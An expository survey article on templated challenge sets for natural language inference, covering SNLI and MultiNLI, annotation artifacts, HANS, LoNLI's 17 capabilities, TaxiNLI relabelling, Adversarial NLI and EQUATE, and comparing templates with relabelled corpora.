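# Templated test sets for the reasoning abilities of natural language inference models

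## Natural language inference and why it needs special test sets

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one piece of text, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. Assuming the premise is true, a system labels the pair *entailment* if the hypothesis must be true, *contradiction* if it must be false, and *neutral* if it could be either. The task goes back to a series of public competitions in "recognizing textual entailment" that ran from 2005 to 2011. The first competition used only two labels, and *Survey of NLU Benchmarks Diagnosing Linguistic Phenomena* (AL Jallad, Ghneim and Rebdawi, 2025) dates the three-label version to 2008.

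Researchers treat NLI as a general check on language understanding because a system can go wrong on almost any feature of a language, such as negation, quantities, word order, time, or who "she" refers to. But they can't tell from one overall accuracy figure which of these features a model can handle. Researchers try to find out with templated test sets. They write sentence patterns with blanks, each pattern meant to require one ability, and a program fills the blanks to make many test questions whose right answers are known in advance.

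For an example of each label, take the photo caption "Two dogs are running through a field." Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, used it to explain the task to the people who wrote their data:

- Entailment: "There are animals outdoors."
- Neutral: "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
- Contradiction: "The pets are sitting on a couch."

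The contradiction holds only if both sentences describe the same dogs at the same moment. Bowman and colleagues give the example of one sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific and another about a boat sinking in the Atlantic. These contradict each other if there was a single sinking, and are neutral if there may have been two. Always assuming a single event doesn't work, because then a sentence about a Supreme Court appointment would contradict one about somebody's lunch. Bowman and colleagues mostly removed the problem from their data by tying both sentences to one photograph. Anyone who writes test sentences without a photograph needs another way to establish whether they describe the same event.

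### Two crowd-written corpora

Bowman and colleagues built the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). They hired about 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. Each worker saw a photo's caption, but not the photo, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. Workers therefore wrote each sentence to fit a label they had already been given.

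The resulting dataset has 570,152 premise-hypothesis pairs. For about a tenth of them, four more workers each labelled the pair, and any label chosen by at least three of the five people became the gold label, which the benchmark counts as correct. At least three people agreed on 98% of these pairs, and all five agreed on 58%.

Captions describe concrete visual scenes, so SNLI contains little about time, belief or obligation. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MultiNLI (often MNLI) to fill this gap. Its 433,000 pairs were collected by the same method as SNLI's, but with premises from ten genres, including telephone conversations, travel guides, fiction and the 9/11 Commission's report. Only five of the genres occur in the training data, so test scores are reported separately for those five ("matched")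 and the other five ("mismatched").

### The models under test

Most of the models in this literature descend from BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained in two steps. In pre-training, they hid about 15% of the words and word fragments in a large body of books and Wikipedia text and trained a neural network to predict them from the context on both sides. In fine-tuning, they added one output layer and continued training the whole network on labelled examples of a particular task. For NLI, the premise and hypothesis enter as a single sequence with a separator between them, and the output layer produces a probability for each of the three labels. A model "fine-tuned on MultiNLI" was fine-tuned on the 392,702 labelled training pairs in that corpus. A tester can then run it on premise-hypothesis pairs from any other source.

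RoBERTa and DeBERTa are improved versions of BERT. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) found in *RoBERTa* that BERT had been trained too little, and repeated its pre-training with better settings. *DeBERTa* (2020) introduced an architecture that gives each word two vectors, one for content and one for position. BERT's larger version reached 86.7% accuracy on MultiNLI, and its two successors reached 90% or slightly more.

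A large language model, the kind behind current chat assistants, can do the task without fine-tuning on NLI data. The tester writes a prompt that explains the task, gives the premise and hypothesis, and lists the permitted answers, perhaps with a few solved examples. A program then extracts the label from the model's output. The wording of the prompt becomes part of the test, and so does the definition of the labels, because the model has not learned from fine-tuning which cases count as "neutral".

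### Right answers without the premise

High scores like BERT's don't necessarily show that a model can tell whether one sentence follows from another, because a classifier can often predict the label from the hypothesis alone. Two groups showed this in 2018 by hiding the premise. Without it, a classifier should do no better than always guessing the most common label, which gives about 34% on SNLI. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple word-counting classifier on hypotheses alone and got 67.0% on SNLI and 53.9% on matched MultiNLI. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, got 69.0% on SNLI with a neural model, and beat the most-common-label guess on six of the ten NLI datasets they tried.

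The clues come from the way workers wrote to order. Asked for a false sentence, many of them reached for a negation. One SNLI premise has a woman selling bamboo sticks, and its contradiction is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." Across the corpora "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" all point to contradiction. So does "cat" in SNLI, probably because so many of the photos show dogs. Entailed hypotheses lean on vague words such as "animal" and "outdoors", both of which appear in the example that the workers saw in their instructions. Gururangan and colleagues call such patterns *annotation artifacts*: regularities in the data that give the label away without any reasoning. Poliak and colleagues measure how strongly a word *w* gives away a label *l* with a simple ratio:

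$$p(l \mid w) = \frac{\text{count}(w, l)}{\text{count}(w)}$$

A word's ratio for a label is the share of the word's occurrences that come with that label. If "nobody" occurred only in contradictions, its ratio for contradiction would be 1, and a model could label every pair containing it from that word alone.

Full models, which see both sentences, also appear to rely on these clues. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into an easy part, which their premise-blind classifier got right, and a hard part, which it got wrong. The best of the three models they tested scored 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard one. Since 72.7% is still far above guessing, the model was using the premise to some extent, though less than its overall 86.5% suggested. They point out that removing the easy pairs would not repair the corpus. If every contradiction containing "no" were deleted, "no"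 would become a sign of the other two labels. The bias comes from how often words appear with each label, rather than from faults in individual pairs. Researchers still routinely use hypothesis-only models as a check. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), for example, includes one built on a pre-trained transformer.

A hypothesis-only check cannot catch a shortcut that uses both sentences. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, give the example of the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". A model can label this pair correctly by parsing the passive, or by assuming that a premise entails any sentence made from its words. Swapping the two nouns in the premise makes the shortcut fail. Among MultiNLI training pairs whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise,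 McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 that fit the shortcut and 261 that break it. A test set made by the same process will have much the same imbalance, so a model that relies on the shortcut will lose very little accuracy on it.

### What a challenge set is

A *challenge set* is a test set designed to examine chosen phenomena, whereas an ordinary benchmark samples from text and so inherits the frequencies of that text. Yonatan Belinkov and James Glass draw this distinction in their survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018). They say that ordinary benchmarks are good for measuring average performance but may miss a wide range of phenomena that are rare in the source text.

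A *held-out test set* is a portion of a corpus that the makers keep out of training, such as SNLI's 10,000 test pairs. It measures how a model will do on more of the same. A challenge set deliberately departs from the training data, so a model can score 90% on one and 10% on the other without either figure being wrong. Which of them matters more depends on the purpose, and Belinkov and Glass note that it isn't obvious one should expect a system to do well on specially chosen cases. (MultiNLI, despite the "challenge corpus" in its title, has held-out test sets of the ordinary sort.)

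A *probing classifier* is trained to predict a linguistic property of sentences, such as whether they contain a negation, from the vectors that an already trained network computes for them. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes this method. If the classifier succeeds, this indicates that the vectors contain the information, although a powerful enough probe may simply have memorised its own training data. Success also does not show that the network uses the information when it labels a pair. A challenge set, by contrast, records the model's answers but gives no direct view of how the network arrived at them. The term "probe" is used loosely in this area. *Probing Natural Language Inference Models through Semantic Fragments* (Richardson, Hu and colleagues, 2019) uses it for giving models premise-hypothesis pairs to label, so its datasets are challenge sets in the sense used here.

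The third related method is *adversarial collection*. To build *Adversarial NLI* (ANLI), Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) showed a worker a short passage and a target label and asked for a hypothesis that a particular model would get wrong. The worker saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later rounds. Other people then checked the label of every pair the model had apparently got wrong. They confirmed only about half of these labels, so many of the other pairs were probably disputable rather than real model errors. Nie and colleagues ran three rounds, training a stronger model on the new data after each one.

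ANLI's test set thus consists of examples that a model got wrong, so the BERT model that served as the opponent in round one scores exactly zero on that round's test. This method can reveal weaknesses that nobody had thought to look for, which a challenge set can't easily do. But it doesn't measure any one ability, because ANLI's examples have no built-in label for the reasoning they need. *LoNLI* (Tarunesh, Aditya and Choudhury, 2021) also objects that models still fail on much simpler examples after going through the adversarial process.

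### From FraCaS to templates

Challenge sets are older than the corpora whose gaps they now cover. In 1996 Robin Cooper and colleagues published the FraCaS test suite, 346 hand-made problems in sections on quantifiers, plurals, ellipsis, comparatives, time and other topics from formal semantics. Each problem had one or more premises, a yes-or-no question and an answer, which was "don't know" when the premises didn't settle the question. Bill MacCartney later added a declarative hypothesis to each question, as *Computational Semantics and Evaluation Benchmark for Interrogative Sentences via Combinatory Categorial Grammar* (2023) recounts, and this turned FraCaS into an NLI dataset. According to AL Jallad and colleagues, the original project ran no evaluations, and the first came in 2009, when MacCartney and Christopher Manning used part of the suite. They add that the suite is too small to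 extrapolate much from a score.

*Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* describes a gap of about two decades before such sets became popular again, and suggests that large-scale statistical evaluation may have displaced them. New sets for machine translation were appearing by 2017, and several for NLI followed in 2018. GLUE, a popular collection of language tasks, included a diagnostic set of 1,104 pairs in four categories: word meaning, sentence structure, logic, and world knowledge. Max Glockner, Vered Shwartz and Yoav Goldberg took sentences from SNLI and replaced individual words with synonyms, antonyms and the like. Richardson and colleagues argued that this first wave mostly covered simple inferences about words and negation, and that it was sometimes hard to tell which phenomenon a pair tested because the sets relied on altered corpus sentences. Some researchers still write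 every pair by hand, as Rocchietti, Achena and colleagues (2022) did for the 4,000 pairs in *FANCY*, which cover negation, common sense and related topics.

McCoy and colleagues generated theirs. Their set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), targets three shortcuts, each a narrower version of the one before:

- Lexical overlap: a premise entails any sentence built from its words.
- Subsequence: a premise entails any unbroken stretch of itself. This one wrongly gets "The actor danced" from "The doctor near the actor danced".
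- Constituent: a premise entails any complete grammatical unit inside it. This one wrongly gets "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran".

For each shortcut, HANS has five sentence patterns on which the shortcut gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one, with 1,000 examples generated from each pattern, 30,000 in all. Every noun is a plausible subject for every verb, so that a model doesn't reject a hypothesis just because it sounds odd. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the line between neutral and contradiction was often unclear for these sentences. All four models tested, including BERT, were nearly perfect where the shortcut worked. Where it failed, they mostly scored below 10%, while random guessing would score 50%.

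HANS is built around errors that its authors expected models to make. The same device can test abilities directly, with each pattern written for something a competent reader can do. LoNLI, the set that Tarunesh and colleagues built, does this with 363 patterns and 1,000 examples from each. They call such a pattern a *template*: a premise and a hypothesis with blanks, or slots, and one fixed label. Here is their template for the word "and", with one instance of it:

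| | Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | {NAME1} and {NAME2} are {ADJ}. | {NAME1} is {ADJ}. | entailment |
| Instance | John and Harry are apathetic. | John is apathetic. | entailment |

The label holds for any two names and any adjective that describes people one at a time, so the list of fillers can include "good" and "kind" but not "alike".

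## What counts as one reasoning capability

The template for "and" tests one narrow thing, but Tarunesh and colleagues count it towards a wider ability they call Boolean reasoning. Boolean is one of 17 headings in LoNLI, each with its own score. The meaning of each score depends on whether its heading covers a single ability.

Tarunesh and colleagues call each heading a *capability*, a term they took from CheckList. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList as a method and a software tool for testing language models the way engineers test programs. Engineers often test a program one component at a time, but modern language models rarely have separately built components, so there is no negation component to test. CheckList users instead decide which abilities a task calls for and write tests of the model's behaviour for each one. Tarunesh and colleagues define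 a capability as a feature that people expect a model to have.

That definition is loose. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest ten capabilities to start with, and some of them, such as fairness and robustness to typos, aren't reasoning. Others are broad, such as "logic", which covers symmetry, consistency and the handling of conjunctions. Ribeiro and colleagues say the list is not exhaustive and that users should add capabilities specific to their task.

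Tarunesh and colleagues warn in a footnote that their capabilities do not correspond directly to human cognitive abilities. A person may need several cognitive abilities to answer one question about distances. "Spatial capability" in LoNLI therefore means success on the templates under the heading "spatial", and does not imply that people or models have a distinct faculty for space.

### From TaxiNLI's 15 categories to LoNLI's 17

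LoNLI's list extends an earlier one. Joshi, Aditya and colleagues (2020), in *TaxiNLI*, sorted the reasoning in NLI into 15 categories and labelled about 10,000 MultiNLI pairs with them. Two of them, Somak Aditya and Monojit Choudhury, later worked on LoNLI. The categories fall into three groups:

- Linguistic: the inference stays inside the text, as when the hypothesis swaps in a synonym.
- Logical: the reader must reason beyond the wording, but needs no outside facts.
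- Knowledge: the reader needs facts that the text doesn't give.

Tarunesh and colleagues wanted a set of capabilities that is easy to extend, has as little overlap as possible, and covers what occurs in public NLI datasets. They judged that TaxiNLI met these criteria, partly because it includes only categories that a significant number of existing examples need.

That last rule had removed numerical reasoning, because a pilot study found few examples of it in MultiNLI. The rule makes sense for labelling MultiNLI but matters much less for writing templates, which can produce as many numerical examples as needed. Tarunesh and colleagues put the category back and added a fourth group, pragmatic, for what a sentence conveys beyond its literal content. Its two categories are *presupposition*, which is what a sentence takes for granted, and *implicature*, which is what a speaker suggests without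 stating it. For example, "William's wife is tactful" presupposes that William has a wife. Presupposition includes TaxiNLI's linguistic category factivity, which covered facts that the premise assumes.

| Group | Capability | What LoNLI's templates cover |
|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | Lexical | synonyms, antonyms, more general words |
| | Syntactic | omitted words, as in "Nancy is too" |
| Logical: connectives | Negation | "not", "never", "hardly" |
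| | Boolean | "and", "or", lists matched by "respectively" |
| | Quantifier | "all", "some", "none" |
| | Conditional | "if" |
| | Comparative | "taller", "tallest" |
| Logical: mathematical | Numerical | counting, adding, subtracting, comparing numbers |
| Logical: deduction | Relational | relationships between the people or things mentioned |
| | Spatial | position, compass directions, distance |
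| | Temporal | before and after, clock times, order of events |
| | Causal | paired actions such as teaching and learning |
| | Coreference | whom or what "he", "she" or "it" refers to |
| Knowledge | World | which country a city is in |
| | Taxonomic | what kind of thing something is |
| Pragmatic | Presupposition | what a sentence takes for granted |
| | Implicature | what a speaker suggests without stating it |

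### Other ways of dividing the same ground

Researchers have not agreed on a list of reasoning capabilities. AL Jallad and colleagues compared several diagnostic sets and found no naming convention or standard set of phenomena. Ellipsis, the omission of words that a reader can fill in, is a top-level category in FraCaS, but GLUE's diagnostic set puts it under sentence structure and LoNLI puts it under its syntactic category. FraCaS has no category for logic. AL Jallad and colleagues suggest that linguists supervise the building of one global hierarchy.

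Tarunesh and colleagues considered the GLUE categories and rejected them as too overlapping and too closely tied to one dataset. GLUE's set has only 1,104 pairs, but its four broad categories contain 1,440 entries in total because one pair can belong to several. For example, the pair with the premise "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" and the hypothesis "I have never seen a hummingbird" counts as a quantifier example under word meaning and as a double negation under logic. GLUE's "richer logical structure" subcategory combines time and numbers, according to *Predicting Human Psychometric Properties Using Computational Language Models* (2022), whereas LoNLI separates them.

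*GLUE* (2018), which introduced the set, calls its categories "just one lens" and says they don't rest on any particular linguistic theory. It advises readers to compare models but not categories, since its authors picked the examples by hand and NLI has no natural distribution of inputs. Tarunesh and colleagues do compare categories when they call some capabilities harder than others. Cleaner boundaries between the categories don't remove this problem, because a category's difficulty still depends on which templates somebody wrote for it.

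Nie and colleagues sorted Adversarial NLI examples by how their workers had fooled the models, using six types: numerical and quantitative, reference and names, standard, lexical, tricky, and reasoning and facts. These types work well for describing errors. For example, they could report that numerical reasoning fell from 38% of the development examples in round one to 17% in round three. But "tricky" is not a capability, so it makes a poor heading for a set of templates.

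People also find some categories much easier to recognise than others. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) gives agreement scores for a finer version of this scheme, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Annotators agreed well on whether an example involved counting (0.91) or negation (0.73). They agreed much less on comparatives and superlatives (0.36) and on coreference (0.28), and hardly at all on the broad "reasoning" tag (0.16). All of these except the "reasoning" tag have a close counterpart among LoNLI's capabilities. Template authors avoid the difficulty by choosing a category first and then writing sentences for it, but this doesn't make the boundaries between categories any clearer.

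A *semantic fragment* has a much sharper boundary because a set of rules generates its sentences. Richardson and colleagues, following the logician Ian Pratt-Hartmann, define it as a subset of a language together with a semantics that translates its sentences into a formal system, such as first-order logic. The correct label follows from this formal meaning. Six of their eight fragments cover negation, Boolean coordination, quantifiers, counting, conditionals and comparatives. The other two cover monotonicity, which concerns when a reader may replace a word with a more general or more specific one ("every dog ran" entails "every small dog ran").

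Defining a capability by a logic fragment makes clear which sentences belong to it, but doesn't isolate one skill. Richardson and colleagues included basic negation and Boolean operators in all their other fragments to keep the examples natural. One of their conditional patterns states that Dave visited Israel and that if he did, Bill visited Russia. To conclude that Bill visited Russia, a model has to handle both "and" and "if". Logic fragments also suit some of LoNLI's capabilities better than others. First-order logic can settle what follows from "every", but the fact that Lahore is in Pakistan would have to be added separately.

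Unlike the schemes above, which classify examples, *LiTEx* (2025) classifies the reasons people give for a label. It uses 1,002 SNLI pairs, each with three written explanations for the same label, and sorts the explanations into eight categories. Six rely on the text: coreference, syntactic, semantic, pragmatic, absence of mention, and logical conflict. The other two rely on world knowledge, either of facts or of social norms and typical causes. Two annotators agreed closely on a separate sample of 201 explanations (Cohen's kappa of 0.862, where 1 is perfect agreement).

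For 613 of the 1,002 pairs, or 61.2%, the explanations fell into more than one category. The share was 78% for entailments and 48% for neutral pairs. In one case, two people justified the same label differently. One pointed out that people don't normally wear a sweatshirt with a tank top, and the other that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska. If people can reach the same label by different kinds of reasoning, there may be no single capability that a pair requires.

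This objection is weaker for templates than for SNLI, because photo captions leave much more unstated than a sentence like "George and Michael are from Germany and Australia respectively". People also wrote the explanations after the label was settled, so an explanation may not describe how anyone reached it. Some of the distinctions are also slight. For example, "A man cannot be both tall and short at the same time" counts as logical conflict, while "Tall and short are not the same" counts as semantic. Still, a template's heading records what its author had in mind, and a model may reach the answer another way.

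### Templates that need more than one capability

Even with short, controlled sentences, Tarunesh and colleagues could not fully separate the capabilities they test. One of their spatial templates gives the distances from one city to two others and asks which is nearer. In one instance, Manchester is 67 miles from Pittsburg and 27 miles from Kansas, and the hypothesis is that Manchester is nearer to Kansas. Getting this right requires understanding that "nearer" means a smaller distance and that 27 is less than 67. They acknowledge that the template needs both spatial and numerical understanding, but they count its score as spatial. To find out which part a model got wrong, a tester has to look at another template, such as LoNLI's numerical one, which compares how many coins two people own. A model that passes the coin template but fails the distance one probably has trouble with "nearer",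 though the unfamiliar wording could also be the cause.

Relational reasoning overlaps with almost everything else in the logical group. A model has to follow relations between people to see that Fiona taught Ruth if Ruth learnt from Fiona, or that Peter is taller than George if he is taller than somebody who is taller than George. Tarunesh and colleagues say that most of their logical templates test this implicitly, so they wrote only three of their 363 templates for the relational heading itself. The score under that heading is therefore weak evidence about relational reasoning in general, and a model that lacked the ability would make most of the resulting errors under other headings.

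Implicature raises a different difficulty. Somebody who hears "some of the balls are purple" will usually take it that not all of them are, because otherwise the speaker would have said "all". Linguists call this a *scalar implicature*, since "some" and "all" lie on a scale of strength. Nobody can draw it without knowing what the two words mean, so an implicature template of this kind also needs the quantifier capability. But the two headings demand opposite answers. LoNLI contains the following template twice:

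| Heading | Premise | Hypothesis | Gold label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifier | Some of the {OBJS} are {COLOR}. | All of the {OBJS} are {COLOR}. | neutral |
| Implicature | Some of the {OBJS} are {COLOR}. | All of the {OBJS} are {COLOR}. | contradiction |

In strict logic, "some" is compatible with "all", so the label is neutral. In conversation, "some" suggests "not all", so the label is contradiction. The text doesn't indicate which reading to use, so a consistent model must fail one of the templates. BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of BERT all answered "contradiction" every time, scoring 100% under implicature and 0% under quantifier. Another template also appears twice, labeled neutral under Boolean and contradiction under implicature. Two objects lie on a table, somebody asks for one of them, and the hypothesis says that the person also asked for the other. RoBERTa took the logical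 reading of this template almost every time, although it had taken the conversational reading of "some". The models' failures on these four entries show which reading they prefer, rather than a missing skill.

Other researchers have dealt with overlap by merging categories or allowing several at once. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) did both in a scheme for explaining why annotators disagree. It has a single category for coreference between events and between people, because deciding whether two sentences describe the same event often depends on whether they mention the same people. LoNLI also combines capabilities in a few templates under the heading "multiple". One starts from "Evelyn is weaker than Billy but not Michael", which mixes comparison, negation and omitted words. Tarunesh and colleagues see such combinations as a way to make harder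 templates.

### Does training on one capability help with another?

Tarunesh and colleagues also tested whether the capabilities in their test set are separate. They used two versions of RoBERTa-large, one only pre-trained and one also fine-tuned on MultiNLI.

In the *leave-one-out* experiment, Tarunesh and colleagues removed all examples of one capability at a time, fine-tuned the model on the other 16, and tested it on all 17. If the other 16 taught everything the missing one needs, the model should still do well on it. It mostly did not, with accuracy on the missing capability averaging 70.5 ± 20.7% for the MultiNLI version and 64.8 ± 16.6% for the other. With Boolean left out, both versions scored 57% on Boolean and close to 99% on the rest. The drop was also large for comparative, conditional, coreference, quantifier, spatial, temporal and implicature. They conclude that most capabilities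 need some information that the others don't supply.

In the *bring-one-in* experiment, Tarunesh and colleagues reversed the procedure, fine-tuning the MultiNLI version on a single capability and testing it on all of them. Training on one other capability raised numerical accuracy by an average of 12.9 points (± 11.8) and spatial accuracy by 10.4 points (± 14.2). The other templates contain hardly any information about numbers or space, and they attribute the gains to spurious patterns.

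Such patterns could arise because the templates share their layout and many of their fillers, with short sentences about named people and hypotheses that mostly repeat words from the premise. Neutral examples are also scarce in LoNLI because they are hard to generate automatically. A model that learns from any one capability to stop answering "neutral" will gain points on the others, including the numerical ones, without learning anything about numbers. BERT's results fit this explanation. Fine-tuning it on IMPPRES, a generated dataset about implicature and presupposition, raised its accuracy by 12.1 points on LoNLI's taxonomic templates and 8.7 on the numerical ones, but only 2.7 on the implicature ones.

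The same patterns can raise or lower the leave-one-out scores, which makes them hard to interpret. A model may do well on a capability left out of training because its templates look like the others, making the capabilities seem more alike than they are. It may also do badly for reasons unrelated to reasoning. The templates may use wording absent from the training examples, such as "respectively", or a shortcut that worked on the other 16 capabilities may give wrong answers on this one. Duplicated templates cause some of these errors. When the quantifier examples are left out, the training data still contains the some/all template with the label "contradiction", but that answer is marked wrong on the quantifier test, so part of the low quantifier score comes from conflicting labels.

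A better experiment would vary the wording and the skill independently. Researchers could train one model to compare numbers of coins and another on sentences that are just as similar to the test sentences but contain no numbers, then compare how much each improves on questions about distances phrased in several new ways. The result would still apply only to the models they trained. The figures above come from BERT and RoBERTa after fine-tuning on LoNLI or a similar set, so they are weak evidence about a current large language model that answers the same questions from a prompt.

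## Why authors write templates instead of relabelling existing corpora

A researcher can test whether a model understands "if" without writing new sentences, by going through the hundreds of thousands of labelled pairs in MultiNLI and marking those whose label depends on a conditional. TaxiNLI took this approach, but LoNLI, a later paper that shares two authors with it, used templates. The argument for templates is that natural pairs mix abilities, leave some abilities out, keep the artifacts of their corpus and take skilled labour to sort. The author of a template can change one word at a time and know how the change affects the label.

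### The work of relabelling

To build TaxiNLI, Joshi and colleagues drew 10,071 pairs from MultiNLI, spread evenly over the three labels and the ten genres. In a pilot, one annotator tagged about 300 pairs using a manual that defined every category. The annotator found the manual hard to digest and understood some definitions differently from the people who wrote them, so Joshi and colleagues replaced it with a branching questionnaire. Annotators gave the NLI label first and then answered simple questions, such as whether they had needed facts from a history book or a news article. Neutral pairs needed their own questionnaire, because their hypotheses often had too little connection with the premise for any category to apply. Joshi and colleagues then hired two people, trained each individually and reviewed finished batches with them. They decided against the usual crowdsourcing sites because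 that much training would cost too much there.

The two annotators still disagreed a good deal. On 600 pairs that both of them tagged, their average Fleiss' kappa was 0.226, much closer to chance than to full agreement. Joshi and colleagues also computed the overlap between the two sets of categories chosen for each pair, $C_1^i$ and $C_2^i$, and averaged it over the $N$ pairs:

$$\text{IOU} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|C_1^i \cap C_2^i|}{|C_1^i \cup C_2^i|}$$

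Agreement on the categories was 0.241, which roughly means that if either person ticked a category for a pair, there was a one in four chance that both did. Joshi and colleagues call this reasonable overall, but figures this low mean that TaxiNLI's category labels depend heavily on who did the tagging. Agreement was weakest for the syntactic, relational and world-knowledge categories. The annotators gave the gold NLI label 86.7% of the time, so they mostly understood the sentences but often disagreed about which abilities the sentences called for.

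For *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, Adina Williams, Tristan Thrush and Douwe Kiela had one annotator with ten years' training in linguistics tag all 3,200 development pairs of Adversarial NLI. Choosing from 40 tags took the annotator several hundred hours. A tag applied only if a person would need that phenomenon to reach the label. A program can't make that judgement, because it can find the word "not" in a sentence but can't tell whether the answer depends on it. A second expert tagged 300 of the pairs again in about 35 hours, or seven minutes a pair.

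These two experts agreed on 72% of decisions about the broad tags and 91% of decisions about the detailed ones. Williams, Thrush and Kiela compare these figures with a chance level of 50%, which is too low for rare tags and makes the 91% look more impressive than it is. Two people who each tagged 5% of the pairs at random would agree on about 90% of all pairs, because both would leave nearly everything untagged.

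Researchers have handled disagreements between annotators over tags in opposite ways. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* describes a plan to release every tag that either expert used. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, which also relied on experts, kept only the tags that both annotators chose.

Tarunesh and colleagues wrote all of LoNLI's templates in close to 40 hours, and nobody had to tag the results afterwards. Comparing this with the work of tagging Adversarial NLI makes templates look better than they are, since Adversarial NLI's 3,200 pairs are all different problems, while LoNLI's 363,000 examples are variations on 363. Still, templates are much easier to extend, because an author can add a capability by writing a few more, while a relabeller who adds a tag has to reread the whole corpus. Relabelled data does extend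 well in other ways. For example, *Analyzing the Effects of Reasoning Types on Cross-Lingual Transfer Performance* (2021) carries TaxiNLI's category labels over to other languages.

Tagging may also become faster. *LiTEx* includes a prompt that tells a language model to pick every reasoning category that could support a pair's label. A model can do this in far less than seven minutes a pair, but it would face the same unclear category boundaries that led human annotators to disagree. So disagreement is probably a more lasting reason to avoid relabelling than annotation time.

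### Pairs that need several abilities at once

TaxiNLI's annotators assigned an average of 1.6 categories per pair. In Adversarial NLI, adding up the shares of pairs with each of the five broad tags gives an average of 1.8 to 2.0 tags per pair, depending on the round. In one Adversarial NLI pair, the premise describes the German industrialist Eduard Schulte as one of the first to warn the Allies of the Holocaust, and the hypothesis calls him the only person who did. An expert annotator tagged this pair for both ordinal numbers and pragmatic reasoning. If a model gets it wrong, we can't tell from the answer which of the two caused the error.

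Even corpora built around one ability can include sentences that require others. A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that readers can resolve only by understanding the situation. In one, a cookstove is warming a kitchen and the lamplight makes "it" seem even warmer, and the reader has to work out whether "it" is the kitchen. Tarunesh and colleagues considered using such sentences, but say they would need careful re-annotation because some may also require lexical or Boolean reasoning.

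A relabeller has two replies. One is to keep only the pairs with a single tag, though with agreement as low as TaxiNLI's, a different annotator would have put a second tag on many of them. The better reply is statistical. Joshi and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts whether a model answers a pair correctly from all 15 category tags at once, along with the lengths of the two sentences. This estimates the effect of each category while holding the others fixed. It works best if categories don't usually occur together, and in TaxiNLI most correlations between categories were weak. (Boolean and quantifier were an exception, and nearly a quarter of the pairs that had both came from telephone conversations.)

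Mixing makes a single error hard to explain, but it is less of an obstacle to estimating a category's difficulty across thousands of pairs. The regression needs enough examples of each category, however, and MultiNLI has too few for some.

### Abilities that a corpus rarely calls for

Joshi and colleagues left numerical reasoning out of TaxiNLI for lack of examples, but some of the categories they kept, including relational and spatial reasoning, were also rare. Only 19 of the 10,071 pairs needed taxonomic knowledge, so a single extra error lowers a model's taxonomic accuracy by about five points. *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks* (2020) found that existing benchmarks contain too little negation, and that a reader can often ignore the few negations there and still choose the right label.

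Word counts give a different impression, since *Probing Language Models for Understanding of Temporal Expressions* (2021) reports that 36% of MultiNLI's development pairs contain a time term. But a premise can mention Tuesday without requiring any reasoning about time, and Joshi and colleagues told annotators to tag a category only if the inference depended on it.

A stronger objection is that only some corpora have these gaps. *EQUATE* (Ravichander, Naik and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier work on real contradictions from Wikipedia and Google News, 29% of which came from mismatched numbers. Among Adversarial NLI's development pairs, the share tagged as numerical ranged from 3.5% for fiction to 39.7% for Wikipedia. So a researcher who finds too few numerical pairs in MultiNLI could look for them in other corpora.

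Ravichander and colleagues did that. EQUATE has five test sets on reasoning with quantities, and three of them use real text:

| Test set | Pairs | Source |
|---|---|---|
| RTE-Quant | 166 | earlier textual entailment competitions |
| NewsNLI | 968 | CNN articles and their summaries |
| RedditNLI | 250 | economics headlines posted on Reddit |
| Stress Test | 7,500 | algebra problems, edited automatically |
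| AwpNLI | 722 | arithmetic word problems, converted automatically |

For NewsNLI, Ravichander and colleagues took summary points that contained a quantity, found the two most similar sentences in the article, and had five crowd workers label each pair. They favoured pairs with little word overlap and had experts check 100 of them. The crowd's majority label matched the experts' in 85% of cases, and experts settled the disagreements. The three natural sets together have fewer than 1,400 pairs, and the researchers say these pairs still mix several kinds of reasoning, so they added two synthetic sets to isolate single skills. In one problem from AwpNLI, a synthetic set, Gary has 73 dollars and spends 55 of them on a pet snake. In the entailed hypothesis he has 18 dollars left, and the contradictory one gives a random wrong number.

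Different models did best on the natural and synthetic sets. OpenAI's original GPT model, from 2018, beat a baseline that always guesses the most common label by an average of 8.6 points on the natural sets and 1.6 points on the synthetic ones. Q-REAS, a program that extracts numbers from the sentences and looks for an equation that fits, beat the same baseline by 0.5 points on the natural sets and 25.8 on the synthetic ones. Most of the difficulty in the natural sets was in understanding the language, and Q-REAS's arithmetic helped little with that.

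### Keeping the corpus's artifacts

Relabelling adds tags to a pair but leaves the sentences and gold label unchanged, so the corpus's artifacts remain. In TaxiNLI, a large share of the negation pairs are contradictions, so a model can do well on "negation" by answering "contradiction" whenever a pair contains "not". Tarunesh and colleagues report that in the templated LoNLI, entailments and contradictions are balanced for most of the keywords they checked.

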